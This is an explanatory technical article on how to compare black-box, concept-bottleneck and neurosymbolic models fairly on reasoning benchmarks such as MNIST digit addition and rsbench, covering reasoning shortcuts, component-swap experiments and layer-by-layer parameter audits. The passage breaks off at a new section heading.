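# Fair comparison of black-box, concept-bottleneck and neurosymbolic models on reasoning tasks

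## The three kinds of model and the tasks used to compare them

Black-box networks, concept-bottleneck models and neurosymbolic models are three designs for systems that have to recognise what is in an input, such as a photograph, and then reason from it to an answer. All three contain a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose numerical settings a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match examples with known answers. The designs differ in what lies between input and answer. A black-box network has only layers whose units carry no intended human meaning. A concept-bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts, which are human-readable properties of the input such as "this digit is a 3" or "a red light is visible", and then computes the answer from them with a layer that it has learned. A neurosymbolic model also predicts concepts, but explicit rules, usually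 written in advance, turn them into the answer. (The word "neurosymbolic" has wider uses in the literature; this is the sense that matters here.)

The rules in a neurosymbolic model are meant to reduce the training data it needs and keep its answers consistent with known facts. Concept-bottleneck models use concepts that are meant to let people inspect and correct predictions. A black-box network offers neither set of benefits, but it needs no rules or concept labels. Comparing these benefits is hard because published models tend to differ not only in design but also in image format, network size, labels and tuning effort.

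To see how the models differ, suppose the input is two images of handwritten digits, a 1 and a 2, and the correct answer is their sum, 3. This task comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), which paired images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and labelled each pair with its sum but not with the individual digits. Below, x₁ and x₂ stand for the two images, x for the pair, c for the concepts and y for the answer.

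### The black-box network

The black-box network maps the pair of images to one of 19 classes, the possible sums from 0 to 18. Its last layer produces 19 scores, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the correct sum for each example. The class labels have no built-in arithmetic meaning. Nothing in the design connects "3" with 1 + 2 or places it between 2 and 4, so the network has to learn from examples that the pairs (0,3), (1,2), (2,1) and (3,0) belong to the same class.

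Manhaeve and colleagues built two black-box networks, neither of which has rules or concepts. The first received the two digit images joined into a single picture. The second ran the same image-processing layers over each digit separately and then combined the results. It trained faster and was more accurate than the first, but still less accurate than the neurosymbolic model. The size of the neurosymbolic model's advantage therefore depended on which black box it was compared with.

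### The concept-bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) writes the model as f(g(x)), where the perception network g turns the input x into concepts c, and the prediction layer f turns the concepts into the answer y. The network g supplies p(c|x) and the layer f supplies p(y|c), so the answer depends on the input only through c.

For the two digits, c could be twenty yes-or-no concepts, ten for each position. A good g gives high values to "the left digit is 1" and "the right digit is 2". The prediction layer must then output 3. It isn't given the rule for addition, but it can learn it from examples. Even a single linear layer, which scores each answer s by a weighted sum of the concepts, is enough. If the score for digits a and b is 2s(a + b) − s², the highest-scoring answer is s = a + b.

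Unlike the black box, the CBM needs concept labels during training. Koh and colleagues define three ways of using them, with L_Y for the error on the answer and L_C for the error on the concepts:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts by minimising L_Y(f(c), y) over the training examples. Only at test time does f receive the predictions of g.
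- Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to its predictions, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g held fixed.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The number λ, greater than zero, sets how heavily concept errors count.

Setting λ to zero removes the concept labels from training and leaves an ordinary network with the same layers. Koh and colleagues used this network, which they call the standard model, as their control.

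Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but f is trained on clean labels and then receives noisy predictions at test time. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training lets errors in the answer change the concepts, which can improve accuracy but also allows leakage, where the concept predictions pass on information about the answer that the concepts themselves don't contain.

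In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, concept-bottleneck models used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify which of 200 species a photograph showed. Their error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for the standard model. The bottleneck therefore increased the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the training method. On the other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard one, so these results do not establish a general loss of accuracy from using a bottleneck.

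### The neurosymbolic model

In DeepProbLog the perception network looks at one image at a time and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. The rest is a short logic program, whose content is that the sum of two images is s if one shows digit a, the other shows digit b, and a + b = s. The program treats every combination of digits as a possible state of the world, multiplies the probabilities within each, and adds up the states in which the sum holds:

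p(y = s | x) = Σ p(a|x₁) · p(b|x₂), over all pairs (a, b) with a + b = s.

In an invented example with s = 3, the network assigns the first image probabilities of 0.05 for digit 0, 0.80 for 1, 0.05 for 2 and 0.02 for 3. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.04, 0.85 and 0.06, in the same order. The remaining probability lies on higher digits, which cannot contribute to a sum of 3.

| Pair (a, b) | p(a\|x₁) | p(b\|x₂) | Product |
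|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.0030 |
| (1, 2) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.6800 |
| (2, 1) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0020 |
| (3, 0) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | 0.6852 |

The model thus gives the answer 3 a probability of about 0.69. Training increases this total by adjusting the digit probabilities, and the formula determines how much each adjustment matters. A small increase in the probability that the first image is a 1 raises the total by 0.85 times that amount, because 0.85 is the probability that the second image is a 2. The same increase for digit 0 raises the total by only 0.06 times that amount. The network can therefore learn to recognise single digits from labels that give only the sum. However, training strengthens whichever pair of digits is already more probable, so if the network had started out favouring 0 and 3, training on the same label would have reinforced the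 error.

A user can replace the rule because it is separate from the network. Manhaeve and colleagues trained the model on single digits, changed the program slightly and tested it on three-digit numbers. The model still worked, though somewhat less well than on single digits because errors accumulate over several images. Their black-box network could not handle the longer input.

Other systems follow the same scheme. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all concept combinations that agree with it under the rules. Two digits have 100 combinations and four digits have 10,000, so the sum soon becomes slow to compute. DeepProbLog reduces the work by compiling the rules into a circuit that computes shared parts only once.

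Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) score rules with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) defines "and" as the product of two degrees of truth. It defines "there exist digits a and b" as a generalised mean over the n valid pairs, calculated by raising each pair's degree of truth to a power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. Training maximises the degree to which the data satisfy the rule. For the four products in the table, the mean is 0.17 when p = 1 and 0.54 when p = 6, the two ends of the schedule used during training in that paper. DeepProbLog gives 0.69 for the same digit predictions. The two systems use the same rule and can use the same perception network, but the network receives different training signals in each, so a result for one may not hold for neurosymbolic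 models in general.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve et al., 2025) also distinguishes rules that act as definitions inside the model, as in DeepProbLog, from rules that act as constraints in the training objective. In the constraint approach, a network predicts the answer directly, and training penalises it for contradicting the concepts. The rules may go unused after training, and the answers are not guaranteed to obey them. Some papers call such a system neurosymbolic too, although it works like a black box with extra outputs when it answers a question.

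On digit addition, the rules help most when data are scarce. With 30,000 training pairs, Badreddine and colleagues report 98.0% accuracy for LTN and 96.0% for a black-box network that processes each digit separately. With 3,000 pairs, the figures are 93.5% and 70.6%. DeepProbLog scored 97.2% and 92.2% on the same two sizes, according to results they took from its own paper. The differences from the black box are large with 3,000 pairs, but LTN and DeepProbLog were given the definition of addition, while the black box had to infer it.

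### Depth, width and other network vocabulary

The digit network in DeepProbLog has two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers slide small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every output of the previous layer.

Depth is the number of layers the data pass through in sequence. This network has five, counting only layers with adjustable settings. Width is the number of units or filters in a layer. The two convolutional layers have 6 and 16 filters, and the three layers after them have 120, 84 and 10 units.

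Trainable parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A fully connected layer from 84 units to 10 has 850 parameters (84 × 10 weights and 10 offsets), and the whole digit network has about 44,000. Weight sharing means using the same parameters for several parts of the input. DeepProbLog applies one digit network to both images, so it uses the same 44,000 parameters for each. By the same arithmetic, a network with identical layers but 19 outputs would need about 99,000 parameters if it received the two images side by side as one picture, because its first fully connected layer would take in 704 numbers instead of 256. Changing the input format therefore more than doubles the parameter count, even though the depth and almost every layer width stay the same.

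Two common techniques keep a network from memorising its training examples. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. At test time all units are active. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Researchers must choose the strength of each technique, and the best strength for one design may not suit another.

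The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. It can affect the results considerably. Badreddine and colleagues found that their neurosymbolic system got stuck at its starting point in about one run out of five, so comparing a single run of each model could have favored either model. They therefore averaged the best ten of fifteen runs for each method they ran, including the black box.

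### Reasoning shortcuts

A neurosymbolic model can give correct answers through concepts that have the wrong meaning, which Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut. The simplest case involves XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that sees images of two handwritten bits and has to output their XOR. Suppose its perception network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The input (0,1) becomes (1,0), whose XOR is still 1, and (1,1) becomes (0,0), whose XOR is still 0. The same holds for the other two inputs, so the model always answers correctly even though it misreads every bit.

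More data of the same kind would not help, because the four inputs just described are the only possible ones. In other tasks, the training set causes the problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a digit-addition model with only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right (3 + 6 and 1 + 4), but for the new pair 2 and 4 it answers 7 instead of 6.

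In digit addition, complete training data prevent a model from misreading digits while still getting the sums right, provided that the same network reads each image separately. Two images of the same digit d must add up to 2d, so a network that gives both images the same value must read each as d. Besides saving parameters, weight sharing therefore helps determine what the concepts mean, so a comparison in which only one model uses it can affect the concepts as well as the accuracy.

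For example, a driving model that follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" may mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop whenever it should. But if the rule changes so that an emergency vehicle may pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the way, the same mistake could lead the model to drive an emergency vehicle into a pedestrian.

Shortcuts arise when several interpretations of the concepts satisfy the rule and the network is flexible enough to learn an unintended one, so neither cleaner data nor a correct rule is enough to prevent them. Labels for the concepts themselves are the most dependable protection. Neurosymbolic models usually train without these labels, which is a large part of their appeal but also the source of this problem.

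### The recurring tasks

Four tasks come up repeatedly in this field. One is digit addition, described earlier. Some variants restrict the training pairs, for instance to pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits, to make shortcuts available.

Kand-Logic, inspired by the paintings of Wassily Kandinsky, presents several small images, each containing three shapes. Each shape is a square, triangle or circle in red, blue or yellow. By default, the answer is yes if all the images have the same grouping of colours (all alike, two alike or all different) or all have the same grouping of shapes. The difficulty is mainly in the rule, since the shapes and colours are fairly easy to recognise.

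SDD-OIA consists of computer-generated street scenes. Using concepts such as traffic lights and pedestrians, the model must decide which of four actions are appropriate: going forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. Bortolotti and colleagues built it as a controllable substitute for BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images, and included it in their benchmark suite, rsbench, with Kand-Logic and the digit tasks.

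The CLEVRER dataset (Yi, Gan et al., 2019) contains 20,000 synthetic five-second videos of colliding objects and more than 300,000 questions about them. The questions are descriptive (what the video shows), explanatory (what caused an event), predictive (what will happen next) or counterfactual (what would have happened without a certain object). The strongest of the original neural baselines answered 86% of the descriptive questions correctly but only 25% of the counterfactual ones, so an overall score can hide where a model fails.

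### Why accuracy and interpretability need separate evidence

A test set with correct labels can settle a claim about a model's accuracy. Testing a claim about interpretability requires checking whether the model's intermediate concepts mean what their names suggest, and whether its answers depend on them as a reader would assume. The model with swapped bits scores 100% on its answers and 0% on its concepts, so no amount of testing against answer labels would reveal the swap.

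A model can also answer accurately when its concepts are poor. In the bird experiment of Koh and colleagues, the standard model named species more accurately than any of the bottleneck models. But a simple linear classifier used to read the bird attributes from the standard model's internal activity had an error of about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models' concepts.

Concept accuracy does not show whether people can correct a model through its concepts. Koh and colleagues tested this on the x-ray task by replacing predicted concepts with true ones and recomputing the grade. The error fell substantially in most of their models, but it rose slightly in a jointly trained model with a very small λ, because the concepts that model had learned no longer matched the true ones well. Corrections also helped less with a linear prediction layer than with a multilayer one, although the two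 had similar task and concept accuracies, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. A claim that users can steer a model through its concepts therefore requires running the intervention and reporting the result.

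## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

On digit addition with 30,000 training pairs, LTN beat a black-box network by two percentage points. A reader could take this as evidence that explicit rules improve accuracy, that neurosymbolic models are the better choice for this task, or that they learn more from limited data. These claims need different experiments, so researchers should decide which one to make before deciding what to hold equal across the models.

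### Three questions and what each requires

| Question | What must be equal | What may differ | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules question: what do explicit rules add when all else is equal? | Data, input format, perception network, labels, training settings, random seeds | Only the part that turns concepts into the answer | In this design and on this task, the rules changed the result by this much |
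| Best-build question: which family does best when its users build it as well as they can? | Task, data splits, scoring, effort allowed for tuning | Architecture, size, training settings | As people now build it, this family does better here; which part is responsible stays open |
| Budget question: which family does best for a fixed budget? | Task, scoring, and the amount of one named resource (parameters, computation or labels) | Everything else, including how each model spends the resource | With this much of this resource, this family does better |

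The question about rules calls for a component swap, an experiment that replaces one part of a model and leaves everything else unchanged. The one unavoidable exception is that the rules also contain information about the task, so the measured effect includes the value of that information.

Derkinderen and colleagues point out that published comparisons of neurosymbolic systems usually change several things at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for three general-purpose frameworks, DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS. Scallop can keep only the few most probable ways of reaching an answer, whereas DeepProbLog searches through all of them. DomiKnowS can attach a separate training error to each concept. If one of these frameworks wins, readers cannot tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

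Someone who only has to pick a system may not care why one model does better than another, provided that each had a fair chance. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), for example, tuned the number and size of the layers in a rule-learning model, as well as the type of logical unit. Ordinary neural networks still achieved the best summary score across the datasets, 0.89, although users cannot extract rules from them. That result favours a neural network for a user who wants accuracy alone. It does not measure how much the rule structure itself lowers performance, because the models differ in many other ways.

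The answer to the budget question can depend on which resource is limited and how difficult the task is. In one version of digit addition, Derkinderen and colleagues measured 97.7% accuracy for a neurosymbolic model and 97.4% for a black-box network, but the neurosymbolic model took 5.15 milliseconds per batch of examples and the black box took 0.38. A user with little computing power could reasonably choose the black box. With ten-digit numbers, the black box was still about fourteen times faster, but its accuracy was 0%, compared with 85% for the neurosymbolic model. Researchers therefore have to specify the resource when they make a claim about a budget. Models with the same number of parameters can still need different amounts of computation.

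### Component swaps in three recent studies

The clearest of the three swaps comes from DeepLog, software by Derkinderen and colleagues that can change how a model uses its rules while keeping the rest of the code. They built three systems on LeNet, a small convolutional network. The neural baseline predicts the sum directly. The second system, with rules in the loss, also predicts the sum directly and uses the rules only as a training penalty. In the third, with rules in the architecture, the rules compute the sum, as in DeepProbLog. All three used the same learning rate, batch size and stopping criterion. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. The two systems with rules used probabilistic logic in these runs.

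| Digits per number | Neural baseline | Rules in the loss | Rules in the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| 2 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 95.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 |

The number of possible sums grows from 19 for single digits to 19,999 for four-digit numbers. A network that predicts the sum directly has to learn all of them from examples, while a network that only classifies digits always has ten classes. The system in the middle column was trained with the same rules as the one on its right, yet it did little better than the baseline. Training with the rules was therefore not enough, and the large gain came from using them to do the addition.

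Derkinderen and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of their software, not as definitive answers. They gave the answer error and the rule penalty equal weight "for simplicity", so a tuned balance might have helped the system with rules in the loss. The choice of logic also mattered more than the presence of rules. The system with rules in the architecture scored 0.9% on single digits when it used Łukasiewicz logic, a form of fuzzy logic whose training signal is often zero.

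Rules about time are a harder test. In *Time to Reason*, Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of images. Each sequence has one yes-or-no label for whether it obeys a rule such as "if A occurs, B must eventually follow". The models never see labels for single images. In the neurosymbolic version, a convolutional network classifies each image and a logic module checks the rule. Two control models replace the logic module with a GRU, a network that reads a sequence step by step and updates a memory, or with a Transformer, which compares all the steps with one another. The image network, data, seeds and training settings stayed the same. On one set of rules with MNIST digits, the average accuracies over ten runs were as follows, in per cent.

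| Module after the image network | Sequences, 2 image classes | Images, 2 classes | Sequences, 8 image classes | Images, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (product fuzzy logic) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 92.7 |
| GRU | 99.5 | 65.8 | 82.5 | 15.5 |
| Transformer | 99.3 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 18.4 |

With two classes, all three models classify sequences almost perfectly, so a table of label accuracy alone would show no benefit from the rules. The image scores differ widely. The image network's largest output is scored as its predicted class. The rule in the logic version gives each output a meaning, but nothing in the GRU version ties a particular output to a particular digit. The GRU version's image network could therefore separate the two digits cleanly and still score close to zero because its outputs are in the opposite order. The low image scores show that the outputs lack the intended meanings,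 but they do not establish that the network cannot tell the images apart.

The same problem affects a smaller swap on digit addition. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), the model identified 95.4% of digits correctly with its logic component. When each of four kinds of learned layer replaced that component, accuracy fell to between 8.6% and 13.2%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The paper concludes that effective learning from such indirect labels requires outside knowledge. The digit scores support a narrower claim, that without the rules the model does not learn which output stands for which digit.

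Andreoni and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on how well each system is built. With eight classes and Gödel logic, another form of fuzzy logic, their own system judged 82.8% of sequences correctly, fewer than the Transformer. A researcher who had tried only that logic could have concluded that rules do not help. In its original form, FuzzyA, an older neurosymbolic competitor, identified 22.0% of the images. Changes to its training objective and one normalisation step raised this to 91.5%. The researchers used the improved version in their main comparison, so their own system led by about one percentage point instead of about seventy.

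In both of these studies, the neurosymbolic models received correct rules. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) compared models that were not given such rules. Each input is eight handwritten digits, where a 1 means "true" and a 2 means "false", and a hidden list of if-then rules determines a yes-or-no answer. The neurosymbolic system starts with an empty rule list. In each generation it trains many variants with different added rules, then selects one to continue from. The black-box baseline uses the same image encoder, followed by a 64-unit layer and a two-unit output layer.

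Across 150 datasets, the median accuracy was above 98% for the baseline and about 99% for the evolutionary neurosymbolic system. These medians do not show that some baseline networks failed to train properly, or that some neurosymbolic runs stalled for many generations because the network had learned to classify every image as the same digit. The systems differed more in how much computation they used. The baseline trains one network for 100 passes through the data, while the neurosymbolic system trains a population of networks for up to 500 generations. Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as a tradeoff for interpretability, since the neurosymbolic system produces a list of rules that people can read.

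This is a looser swap than the other two, because the training method changed along with the prediction layer. It still suggests that much of the advantage in the earlier studies came from being given the rules. However, the task was also easier for a black box, with only two kinds of digit, two possible answers and 20,000 training examples. A direct test would run one task with the rules supplied, with the rules left for the model to learn, and with no rules.

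### Finding the part that produces the gain

Swapping a component can also show that researchers have credited the wrong part of a system. A well-known recent example comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. In June 2025 the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters, attracted wide attention with a reported score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Its designers credited a brain-inspired pair of modules, one for slow planning and one for fast detailed work.

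Two months later, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. Its researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the Transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap. A less prominent feature, the loop in which HRM feeds its answer back into itself and refines it, had a much larger effect. Moving from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and moving from one to eight doubled it.

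HRM and the Transformer are both neural designs without named concepts or explicit rules, so comparing them does not directly show whether rules help. The same check would still suit any neurosymbolic system that comes with a new training procedure, extra data or a refinement loop, since any of these could explain a gain that its designers attribute to the rules.

The effect of removing a part also depends on whether researchers remove it before or after training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) examined a trained copy of HRM's smaller successor, which also refines its answer in repeated steps. The first step alone reached 94.4% of the final accuracy, so the later steps added little. But ARC Prize found that training HRM with more refinement improved even its single-pass answers by more than 15 points. A part can therefore be important during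 training even if it adds little when the trained model runs. To measure what rules contribute, researchers should retrain the model without them.

Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the test procedure accounted for a good part of the score. The model solved 40.0% of puzzles when it voted over 1,000 altered copies of each one, but 29.25% with a single attempt. Comparing the 40.0% with another model's single-attempt score would give the smaller model an advantage of almost 11 points that has nothing to do with its design.

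ARC Prize verified that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The strongest general-purpose models have since scored far higher on both.

### The case against strict matching

Strict matching can itself be unfair, because a design that suits one family of models may handicap another. In the temporal-logic study, for example, the image network outputs at most eight class probabilities per image, which is the input a logic module needs. A GRU might do better with the 1,024 features available one layer earlier. The learning rate and other settings came from an earlier neurosymbolic benchmark, and Andreoni and colleagues did not search extensively for better ones. The neurosymbolic lead of 9 to 14 points in sequence accuracy with eight classes therefore reflects both the rules and a design chosen to suit them.

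This objection limits what a matched comparison can show, but matching is still useful because researchers who let everything vary can no longer tell what the rules contributed. A better response is to repeat the swap in a design that suits the other family. Suppose two perception networks, one suited to rules and one to a black box, gave these invented accuracies.

| Perception network | Learned prediction layer | Explicit rules | Gain from rules |
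|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to rules | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Suited to a black box | 92% | 93% | 1 point |

A study that used only the network in the top row would find that the rules add 15 points. That would be correct for that network, but a user choosing between the best version of each family would gain only 3 points (95% versus 92%). Reporting all four results shows how much the rules add and how the best versions compare. It also shows that the benefit of the rules depends on the network that supplies the concepts.

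Researchers who can run only one matched design should choose the one that favors the model they expect to lose. The HRM analysis in effect did this, since its Transformer was untuned and used less computation. The Transformer did well despite these handicaps, so its result is hard to dismiss. In the temporal-logic study, the losing models were the handicapped ones, and building them better may remove some of their deficit.

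### How the choice of task can favour a family

Even in a perfectly matched comparison, the task can favour one family of models. Manhaeve, Giannini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that researchers too often tailor tasks and datasets to particular methods. Of the 73 popular benchmarks they list, 50 involve distant supervision, where the labels describe the result of the reasoning but not the concepts the network must learn. Such tasks suit models with built-in rules. In digit addition, the standard example, these models can learn the digits from the sums alone.

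The pattern also holds for comparisons among neurosymbolic systems. The survey covers nine systems, including DeepProbLog, that construct proofs and attach probabilities to them. Five of the nine had been tested only on distant supervision. Of the eight proof-based systems that use fuzzy logic, six had been tested on filling in missing links in a database of facts. Manhaeve and colleagues suggest that the computation needed for exact probabilities keeps the probabilistic systems from being used on large databases, a weakness that a ranking based on digit addition alone would not reveal.

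Difficulty matters as much as the type of task. In the DeepLog experiment, the gap between the baseline and the system with rules in the architecture was 0.4 points for single digits and 92 points for four-digit numbers. Reporting only one of these figures could make rules look either unnecessary or indispensable. Single-digit addition leaves almost no room for improvement, and at four digits the baseline has failed completely, so the gap reflects only the other system's performance. The two-digit task, where the scores were 79.4% and 95.6%, is more informative, and a curve over several lengths is better still.

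Digit addition also has an exact rule and a complete set of concepts, which most practical problems lack. When the concepts leave out useful information, a black box can still draw on the rest of the image, which may be why Koh and colleagues' standard model identified birds more accurately than their bottleneck models. A study that aims for general conclusions should therefore include at least one task with incomplete rules or concepts, and the researchers should choose all tasks and difficulty levels before seeing any results.

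## Auditing a published comparison layer by layer

Bortolotti and colleagues used rsbench, their benchmark suite, to test five models: DeepProbLog, LTN, a CBM, a black-box network, and a network that receives its images as CLIP features. CLIP is a large network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and its features are the numbers it produces for an image. The results can easily be read as a comparison between families of models. The appendix describes the networks layer by layer, so readers can check whether that comparison is fair.

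Bortolotti and colleagues built the suite to expose reasoning shortcuts, not to rank the model families. Their main conclusion is that good concepts remain hard to obtain in both purely neural and neurosymbolic models. That conclusion doesn't require the closely matched models that a ranking would.

### The tasks and what the scores measure

The three tasks below are the ones audited here. The sizes come from the project website, *rsbench*.

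| Task | Input | Concepts | Answer | Training examples | Test examples | Out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Two digits, 56 × 28 pixels | Two digits | Their sum | 6,720 | 960 | 5,040 |
| Kand-Logic | Three images, 64 × 64 pixels each | Shape and colour of nine objects | Yes or no | 4,000 | 1,000 | None |
| SDD-OIA | Street scene, 469 × 387 pixels | 21 yes-or-no concepts | Which of four actions are appropriate | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

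The study reports separate F1 scores for labels and concepts for each model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the model's positive predictions are right) with recall (how many of the true positives it finds). On SDD-OIA, the study also reports a label score for out-of-distribution examples, which differ systematically from the training data. All five models learned poor concepts. The black box had the highest label score on the ordinary SDD-OIA test set.

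The out-of-distribution test on SDD-OIA adds the emergency exception for red lights from the earlier driving example. A neurosymbolic model can be given the new rule, and its score then depends largely on whether it can distinguish red lights from pedestrians. A black box and a CBM with a learned prediction layer both encode the old rule in their parameters, so an evaluator cannot directly replace it with the new one. A low score for either may therefore reflect only the lack of the new rule. The test is more informative about concepts when it compares two models that both receive the rule, such as DeepProbLog and LTN.

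### What the digit task rewards

The MNAdd-EvenOdd training set contains only eight pairs of digits, in either order. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd pairs are 1 + 5, 1 + 9, 3 + 7 and 3 + 9. The other 84 of the 100 possible ordered pairs make up the out-of-distribution set.

The shortcuts in this task can be worked out by hand, assuming that one network reads each digit separately and always reads a given digit the same way. If the network reads 6 as one less, it must read 0 and 4 as one more, or the sums 0 + 6 and 4 + 6 will come out wrong. Because it reads 4 as one more, it must read 8 as one less, and so 2 as one more. In general, if 0, 2 and 4 go up by k, then 6 and 8 must go down by k. In the same way, if 1 and 3 go up by m, then 5, 7 and 9 must go down by m. Every reading must lie between 0 and 9, so k and m can each be any whole number from 0 to 5. That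 gives 6 × 6 = 36 ways to read the digits that fit all the training sums, and only one of them is correct.

The website gives the number of shortcuts as 49. The same calculation produces 7 × 7 = 49 if a digit may also be read as 10, which a network with ten outputs cannot do. The argument holds with either number, since both leave plenty of room for error.

The next table shows how four of these readings would score if the network applied them perfectly. The third reading is an example from the website, with k = 5 and m = 4.

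| How the network reads the digits | Digits right | Sums right on trained pairs | Sums right on the other 84 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correctly (k = 0, m = 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even digits correctly, odd digits shifted (k = 0, m = 4) | 50% | 100% | 25.0% |
| All digits shifted (k = 5, m = 4) | 0% | 100% | 9.5% |
| All digits shifted equally (k = 5, m = 5) | 0% | 100% | 40.5% |

The last two models misread every digit, but one gets four times as many new sums right as the other. When k and m are equal, the errors also cancel in many pairs that mix even and odd digits. An out-of-distribution label score can therefore show that something is wrong, but it is a poor measure of how wrong the concepts are.

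The black box has a different problem, because only three of its 19 possible answers (6, 10 and 12) occur in the training pairs. On the ordinary test set it only has to separate three classes, which is much easier than learning addition. Only seven of the other 84 pairs have one of those sums, and training never rewards the network for any other answer, so it can be expected to reach at most about 8.3% accuracy on them. A neurosymbolic model that misreads every digit would beat it. On this task, high ordinary label scores are therefore weak evidence of reasoning in either family, and an out-of-distribution lead for the neurosymbolic model could come entirely from having the rule for addition.

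### Recounting the digit models

The preprint of *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes the layers in its appendix. Two formulas are enough to convert these descriptions into parameter counts. A fully connected layer has (inputs + 1) × outputs parameters, including the offsets. A convolutional layer with square filters k pixels wide has (input channels × k² + 1) × filters. A channel is one component of an image, such as its red values, or the output of one filter in the previous layer.

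The DeepProbLog network receives both digits as one 28-by-56-pixel greyscale image. Its filters move two pixels at a time, so each convolution roughly halves the height and width.

| DeepProbLog layer on MNAdd-EvenOdd | Output size | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 32 filters of 4 × 4 | 32 × 14 × 28 | (1 × 16 + 1) × 32 | 544 |
| Convolution, 64 filters of 4 × 4 | 64 × 7 × 14 | (32 × 16 + 1) × 64 | 32,832 |
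| Convolution, 128 filters of 4 × 4 | 128 × 3 × 7 | (64 × 16 + 1) × 128 | 131,200 |
| Fully connected, 20 outputs | 20 | (2,688 + 1) × 20 | 53,780 |
| Total | | | 218,356 |

The 20 outputs are ten scores for each of the two digits. The network also has two dropout layers with a rate of one half. They add no parameters, so anyone comparing only parameter totals would miss them.

The black box has smaller filters and no dropout. A pooling step after each convolution keeps only the largest value in every 2 × 2 block, which again halves the height and width.

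| Black-box layer on MNAdd-EvenOdd | Output size | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters of 3 × 3, then pooling | 16 × 14 × 28 | (1 × 9 + 1) × 16 | 160 |
| Convolution, 32 filters of 3 × 3, then pooling | 32 × 7 × 14 | (16 × 9 + 1) × 32 | 4,640 |
| Fully connected, 128 outputs | 128 | (3,136 + 1) × 128 | 401,536 |
| Fully connected, 64 outputs | 64 | (128 + 1) × 64 | 8,256 |
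| Fully connected, 19 outputs | 19 | (64 + 1) × 19 | 1,235 |
| Total | | | 415,827 |

Which model is larger depends on which parameters are counted. The black box has 1.9 times as many parameters in total as the DeepProbLog network, but almost 97% of them are in a single fully connected layer. Its convolutions, which do most of the recognition of strokes and shapes, have 4,800 parameters, while those in the DeepProbLog network have 164,576, about 34 times as many.

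If the black box did worse than DeepProbLog on this task, the cause might be the missing rules, the thin convolutions or the lack of dropout. If it did better, the cause might be its larger fully connected layers. A researcher could easily build a closer match by keeping the DeepProbLog network, including its dropout, and replacing the rules with a learned layer from its 20 outputs to the 19 sums. That layer adds (20 + 1) × 19 = 399 parameters, which raises the total by less than 0.2%, to 218,755.

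### One picture or two

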